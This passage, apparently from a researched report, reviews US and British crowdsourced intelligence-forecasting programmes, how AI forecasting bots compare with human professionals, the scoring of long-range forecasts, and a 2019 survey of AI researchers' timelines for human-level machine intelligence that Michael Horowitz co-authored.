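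| Lack of transparency | 8% (2) | People distrust unfamiliar methods |

Some interviewees thought analysts had reasons to avoid the platforms. A market gives a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior analyst's, and it records who was wrong. One interviewee said he had not used the platforms in his work as an analyst because he had taken the participants for bored colleagues without real jobs.

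Interviewees gave the three common answers far more often than the two rare ones. The order of the top three means little, because the counts for bureaucratic politics and lack of interest differ by only one interviewee. The categories also overlap. Samotin and colleagues counted calls for a senior champion as evidence of lack of interest, although a champion is also a remedy for bureaucratic politics. They coded permissively, counting an answer under an obstacle if any of the three researchers saw a connection, and then discussed their differences until they agreed.

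The researchers' main question may have shaped the results more than their coding did. They asked how to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage and make them permanent. People naturally respond by talking about budgets, offices and bosses, and are less likely to mention a website that is hard to use. Transparency also seems to matter more than the 8% figure indicates. When asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, and others wanted to know who the forecasters were.

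The researchers recruited most of the interviewees from people linked to earlier forecasting projects, their own academic contacts, and colleagues whom some of these people recommended. Before the interviews began, Horowitz and his co-authors had already published much of the explanation in the Lawfare article, which blamed bureaucratic resistance and poor communication. The interviews show that informed people inside government shared this view, but they can't show that it is correct. An analyst who had never heard of the market might have given a different answer.

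### A mandate, a champion or better questions

The researchers asked whether analysts should have to mention crowdsourced forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty percent of interviewees supported this requirement. One thought it would make cherry-picking evidence harder as a report moved up the hierarchy, and another saw no other way to get analysts to invest in the tool. Opponents said it would "incentivize checking a box" and might provoke lasting resistance.

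Both sides have a point, and much depends on what the rule requires. If analysts only have to cite a forecast, they can paste the number into a footnote. Requiring them to explain a large disagreement with the forecast would take some thought on their part, and it would apply to fewer reports. US intelligence rules already require analysts to consider alternative views, so an agency could try this without creating a new kind of obligation.

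One interviewee made a more basic complaint, that the designers had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that most major decisions don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or a 40% chance. The Lawfare article assumes the opposite. In its example, a rise in the risk of war with China from 10% to 20% leads a national security adviser to recommend moving forces and consulting allies. Doubling the risk of such a war should matter, but an adviser would also want to know why it had doubled and which response would reduce it, and couldn't learn either from the probability alone.

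Samotin and colleagues think the most important step is to find a champion, a senior official who asks for the forecasts and can pay for them. One interviewee suggested that if the President's Daily Brief carried a few forecasts, other offices would want the same attention for their work. This could plausibly change analysts' incentives, but it wouldn't make a badly chosen question useful, and a programme that depends on one official may end when that person leaves. Some interviewees suggested more direct ways to make the forecasts useful, such as taking questions from the National Security Council's requests or letting analysts write some themselves.

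In *The Limits of Prediction*, CIA analyst Bobby W. (2019) compares good intelligence to a scouting report on an opposing team, but says policymakers want to know the final score. He argues that analysts already do well at short-term forecasts that extend existing trends, but that no method can predict when a sudden break will come. He therefore thinks analysts should spend more effort explaining the situation, describing several possible futures and identifying "signposts" that would show which one is approaching.

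This is more compatible with *Keeping Score* than it sounds. Bobby W. wants analysts to judge the relative likelihood of their scenarios, and forecasters can put a probability on a signpost, such as a troop movement by a certain date. Forecasts on several signposts would give a policymaker more information than a single probability of a distant war, and would let the agency check its analysts' reasoning along the way.

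### What governments have done since

In June 2022 Perry World House published a follow-up, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). Horowitz was by then on leave for government service. In announcing it, the institute reported that the National Intelligence Council planned to pilot a crowdsourced platform again.

The most visible American effort took place outside the agencies. INFER began in 2022 under a University of Maryland laboratory and the software company Cultivate Labs, and the foundation Open Philanthropy provided its initial funding. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, its successor, INFER started with a public site in the hope of adding classified ones. The research organisation RAND helped rebrand it in 2024, and RAND (2025) still hoped to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting operation on policy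 questions. RAND has since closed the platform and left a read-only archive. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts there, slightly more forecasts than the classified market collected. Participants also wrote 183,752 explanations, providing the reasoning that readers of the classified market had missed. The archive's totals don't show how many reports or decisions used the forecasts.

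Britain put its platform, Cosmic Bazaar, inside government from the start, run by the office responsible for standards in British intelligence assessment. It opened in April 2020 to civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies (The Economist, *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, 2021). According to INFER (2023), Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, and the two programmes were preparing to compare their forecasts on identical questions about science and technology. Despite its official backing and large membership, Cosmic Bazaar has also ended, although Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that its work may restart.

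Interest in government crowd forecasting has outlasted the platforms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urged an incoming US administration to resume it and suggested RAND's initiative as one possible operator. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, May 2026) recommends building forecasting into techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. Analysts would then not have to remember to visit a separate website.

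### AI systems as forecasters

*Keeping Score* assumed that good forecasts require a crowd of people, which was still reasonable in mid-2025. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested AI language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that the best scored better than the site's crowd but clearly worse than experts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters led the best AI systems in Metaculus's contests by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025.

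The professionals' lead over bots then disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reported a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with ten professionals only 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots. The gap had been similarly small that spring. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

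These results weaken some of the reasons for the white paper's design. An agency no longer needs thousands of volunteers to get a good forecast, so a classified network's small membership matters less. AI systems can also answer far more questions than a human crowd, update every day and write out their reasons. The choice between polls and markets is less important if an agency can run several systems and average their probabilities. A small panel of skilled people would still be a useful check, because AI systems built in similar ways may make the same mistakes. The Metaculus results don't show how well these systems would use classified evidence.

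Making forecasts easier to produce won't remove the obstacles that interviewees mentioned most. Somebody still has to choose questions that matter to a decision, an office has to take responsibility for the system, and a senior reader has to want the answers. Samotin and colleagues expected AI tools to meet much the same resistance as the crowd platforms. But a rule that only required analysts to cite a forecast would become pointless if software could add a probability to every report without any effort from them. Requiring analysts to explain any disagreement with the forecast would still be worthwhile.

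## Forecasting decades ahead: intelligence reports and AI timelines

Questions in the ACE tournament usually stayed open for a few months, but governments also have to plan decades ahead when they design submarines or regulate AI. Horowitz has worked on forecasts of that length twice. In 2012 he and Tetlock examined the US intelligence community's long-range reports, and in 2019 he helped survey machine learning researchers about the future of AI.

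### The Global Trends reports

About every four years, the National Intelligence Council publishes a Global Trends report on the world 15 to 20 years ahead. The first, from 1997, predicted "the transformation of North Korea" within 15 years and an end to military tensions on the peninsula. Horowitz and Tetlock reviewed the series in *Trending Upward*, a September 2012 Foreign Policy article. By then, almost 15 years had passed and North Korea had tested nuclear weapons.

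The reports made some correct predictions, such as that Saddam Hussein would lose power by 2010, but they often assumed the future would resemble the present. The first two said internal problems would keep China from dominating its region militarily, which was technically correct, but only the report written in 2004 fully recognised China's rise. Neither of the first two mentioned al-Qaeda. Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that an analyst looking 20 years ahead from 1930 would have missed both Hitler's rise and the Second World War.

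Vague wording made much of the series impossible to score. *Global Trends 2025* used the word "could" 220 times, which readers take to mean anything from a minute chance to better than even. A former chair of the council, writing for the consulting firm SMA, thought *Global Trends 2015* had done "pretty well" apart from too much straight-line projection. Without probabilities, nobody can determine whether that verdict is too generous.

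Horowitz and Tetlock proposed attaching probabilities to the reports' claims. They also proposed giving each scenario signposts, as Bobby W. of the CIA also recommended years later, and recording each participant's estimates separately to compare them with various averages.

Numbers would also expose errors that scenarios encourage. When people work through many scenarios in detail, the probabilities they assign often add up to nearly 200%. People also neglect the length of time a forecast covers. Someone who sees a 5% chance of a regime falling in a given week tends to say about 5% for a month too, although the chance over four such weeks is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

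Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later tried something close to signposts in *Future Indices*. They broke scenarios about US-China tensions and the AI industry into near-term measures and asked a crowd to forecast those. The method gives results within months, but accurate forecasts of the measures don't prove that the measures lead to the scenarios.

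Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could do much better than chance when forecasting 15 to 20 years ahead. They still wanted the council to experiment, even if there was an 80% or 90% chance that it had no room to improve. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of working, and success would improve decisions worth $10 billion by 1%. Its expected value is 0.10 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $10 million. Failure would also be useful, because it would show officials how far ahead they can sensibly plan.

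### Would better long-range forecasts help?

That calculation assumes that better forecasts lead to better decisions. Four days after the article appeared, Jon Western, who taught international relations at Mount Holyoke College, questioned this assumption in *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (Duck of Minerva, 2012). He wanted to keep the reports, mainly because they make analysts state their assumptions, but he saw little benefit in making them slightly more accurate and thought policymakers might not use them anyway.

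Horowitz and Tetlock's article offers only the argument from scale in reply to Western's doubt, which isn't enough. Improving a report that nobody acts on is worth nothing, however large the government's budget. Western's doubt also fits what officials later told Samotin and colleagues about the intelligence community's neglected prediction market.

Western also pointed out that a forecast can change the future it describes. If a warning of war leads to successful diplomacy, the warning was useful but scores badly. The article doesn't address this problem. Forecasters could give one probability of war under current policy and another under a new policy, but the government will follow only one of them, so the other forecast can never be scored.

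His last worry was that numbers would give officials an unfounded sense of accuracy. The article has a better answer to this worry, since the word "could" also misleads readers, and a scored record would show how little forecasters know. But officials would start reading 15-year probabilities 15 years before anyone could score them. Horowitz and Tetlock accepted that the work might take decades to produce benefits.

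A deeper objection came from Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University. In his book *System Effects* (1997), he described international politics as a system in which a change in one place has delayed, indirect and unintended effects elsewhere. In a 2012 discussion of the book in the journal *Critical Review*, Jervis said his approach was ambiguous about prediction and suggested that where people cannot foresee what lies ahead, it may be better not to try.

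Tetlock, Horowitz and Richard Herrmann replied in the same issue that complex systems still contain pockets of predictability, and that understanding how systems behave could help forecasters enlarge them. They recommended moderately difficult questions, about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. This is sensible, but choosing such questions already requires a rough forecast of each one. They disagreed with Jervis largely about how big the pockets are, which neither side could settle by argument.

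### What 25-year forecasts have shown

Some evidence came a decade later in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored predictions that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes.

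Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than generalists did. Converted to the ACE tournament's scale, their average Brier score was 0.068, against 0.114 for the generalists. Both groups beat a constant forecast equal to the average rate of change, which would have scored about 0.156 using a rate nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.194 against the generalists' 0.184.

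The specialists also remained accurate over longer forecasts. A standard measure of discrimination is the probability that a forecaster rated a country that went nuclear above one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that this measure fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25 years for proliferation specialists. For border changes, the equivalent figure fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

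These results rest on very few cases. The two groups included only 15 proliferation specialists, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists gave those countries chances of 71% to 75% over 25 years, but they also gave Iran 52%. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the specialists' advantage would have disappeared quickly if Iran had built a bomb and led a chain of other countries to do the same.

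Even so, the study suggests that the pessimism of 2012 was too general. *Trending Upward* compared most experts' five-year forecasts to those of dart-throwing chimps, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, introducing Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, wrote that accurate long-term political forecasting was close to impossible. By 2023 Tetlock and colleagues were complaining that reviewers had exaggerated how badly experts did in *Expert Political Judgment*. The book had no data on whether forecasts beyond five years were futile.

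The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular but not obvious to everyone. A country needs particular materials, technology and political motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. It is harder to say whether expertise helps in forecasting human-level AI, because there are no earlier cases to count and researchers disagree about the steps that would lead to it.

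### The 2019 survey of AI researchers

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of AI researchers' forecasts. Horowitz was the last of its seven authors. The team contacted all 2,652 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018, and conducted most of the survey in September and October 2019. Of those contacted, 524 (20%) responded, but only 296 (about 11%) gave usable forecasts. Respondents had less influential publication records than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities.

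Respondents estimated when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Some gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, then combined the curves by taking the median of each of the two parameters. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

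The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. People who received fixed probabilities gave timelines about 43% shorter, based on a regression coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, although the paper reports 57%. Someone who would have answered 60 years under the other wording would have answered about 34 under this one. The result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested, but Katja Grace and others found the same effect in their 2016 survey, so it is probably real.

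Grace's 2016 survey had produced a similar 50% date, 2058, but for a harder target. It asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Since the newer survey set an easier target, the similar date would mean, if anything, that researchers had become slightly less optimistic. The 49 people whose answers the team could match across both surveys were given the original definition again, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant in so small a group.

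Forecasts for narrower milestones moved the other way. Respondents in 2019 expected 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys to come sooner than respondents to the earlier survey had. They gave a 50% chance that AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. Their dates were earlier even though the newer survey asked when someone would publicly achieve each milestone, while the older one asked only when it would become feasible. The individual dates are imprecise, though, because each milestone received an average of 36.5 forecasts.

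Most respondents expected human-level machine intelligence to be good for humanity. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good long-run outcome, 27% to a good one, 16% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 2% to an extremely bad one such as human extinction. These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 100%.

### How the survey differed from the tournament

Both projects collected numerical probabilities and combined them, but they had little else in common.

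| Feature | Good Judgment Project in the ACE tournament | 2019 AI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Volunteers, with top teams chosen by track record | Authors at two conferences |
| Answers | Open to revision until the question closed | One set of answers, except for the small group surveyed in both years |
| Working method | Alone or in teams | Alone |
| Time covered | 109 days on average | Up to 50 years ahead in one version of the main question |
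| Scoring | Brier score for each day | None at the time, with milestone scores planned |
| Combination | More weight for forecasters with better records | Everyone counted equally |

Publishing machine learning research at a top conference doesn't show that someone can forecast where the field is going, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leading experts don't necessarily make the best forecasts. They planned to score the milestone forecasts and see whether accuracy went with particular views about human-level machine intelligence. That would help only if forecasts of milestones and of human-level machine intelligence are related, and they found no significant correlation between the two in the main sample. But each person forecast only three milestones, so the survey could easily have missed a modest correlation.

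Such distant questions pose their own difficulties for tournament methods. Karger and colleagues (2025) describe the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and neither changed the other's views much.

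In the ACE tournament, teams gained most as news came in and questions neared their end. People making forecasts for 2100 get almost no such news in a few months. The organisers of the forecasts for 2100 therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, which they could check immediately. This rewards people for knowing what others think, even if the others are wrong. The choice of experts also matters, since 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in extinction risks.

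### Checking a forecast against events

One milestone in the 2019 survey was AI beating human players at Atari video games. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2024. DeepMind's Agent57 did it in March 2020, about half a year after most respondents had answered. Respondents in 2016 had put the 50% date in late 2033, so the newer forecast was much closer, although the 2019 respondents had seen three more years of progress.

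A score for this forecast depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose, for simplicity, that respondents thought the chance was the same in every month until it happened, starting in October 2019. A 50% chance by the start of 2024 then implies the following:

| Deadline | Implied probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2020 | 8% | 1.70 |
| Start of 2024 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Start of 2026 | 64% | 0.26 |

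The same belief can look terrible, no better than a coin flip, or fairly good, so a single milestone is weak evidence of the researchers' skill. It is fairer to count how many milestones on a long list are reached on time. Zhang and colleagues did this up to 1 January 2022. The 2019 forecasts implied that 1.65 milestones would be reached by then, with a 95% interval of 0 to 4, and one was. The 2016 forecasts implied 3.92, and two were reached. Researchers had not been too cautious over those first years, but such a short period is a weak test of forecasts for 2034 or 2060.

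### AI timelines since the survey

The 2060 date reflects what researchers believed before modern chatbots. In late 2023, Grace and others surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Yet surveyed researchers also put the 50% date for full labour automation in the 2100s, as a Lawfare article noted. Two descriptions of nearly the same ability produced dates more than half a century apart, so neither date precisely measures what researchers expect.

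Expectations about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive changed quickly in 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin recalls explaining early in the year why people expected AGI later than before, and calls that explanation perhaps the worst-timed thing he has published. His evidence for the reversal includes a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and signs that AI was starting to build itself, though he also gives reasons timelines could still be long. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year.

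Leaders of AI companies also expect AGI soon. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. On 25 November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

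Legg's forecast includes a probability and a deadline, as *Trending Upward* recommended. It will score 0.245 if he is right and 0.845 if he is wrong, provided people can agree on whether a system qualifies. But he and Hassabis are two prominent people at one company, not a sample of researchers, so comparing their dates with 2060 exaggerates how much the field's forecasts have changed.

Horowitz has been more sceptical. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), a Foreign Affairs essay, he and Lauren Kahn argued that superintelligence was probably not imminent. They pointed to persistent weaknesses in AI models, including shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory, and urged Washington to focus on adopting AI that was already available. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 collection by fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, he wrote that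 superintelligence was unlikely that year. Chris McGuire wrote in the same collection that the world "could be entering" an AI takeoff.

Horowitz's forecast for 2026 still looks right in early December. The 2025 essay's evidence is less convincing now because it relied on the weaknesses of models that much stronger ones have since replaced. Its policy advice depends less on the date, since even a powerful invention takes time to spread through an economy, as electricity did. Neither piece gives probabilities, although Horowitz and Tetlock had urged that the Global Trends reports include them.

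### Did the tournament shape the AI survey?

Neither *Forecasting AI Progress* nor Horowitz's 2025 and 2026 writing on AI timelines directly states that it did. The survey paper's acknowledgements don't mention the Good Judgment Project.

The clearest documented link is in the analysis, where research from the tournament informed how Zhang and colleagues combined and discussed the forecasts. They had planned to average respondents' probabilities for each year but switched to the median method, citing among their reasons work by Mellers, Tetlock and others on how averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle. They also cited the two 2015 papers on forecasting accuracy that Horowitz co-wrote.

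Most of the questions came instead from Grace's 2016 survey, which supplied 18 of the 22 milestones and both ways of asking about dates. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both that survey and the 2019 one. The 2019 team reworded the milestones to make outcomes easier to judge, as IARPA had done with its questions, but anyone who planned to score forecasts would have needed to do that.

The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Kahn worked on both the survey and *Keeping Score*, but that white paper appeared more than a year after the survey, so it can't have influenced the survey's design. A biography of Horowitz lists both AI and forecasting methods among his interests. Several members of the survey team also published on AI researchers' views about governance and immigration, so Horowitz's involvement could just as well be explained by an interest in these researchers as a group.
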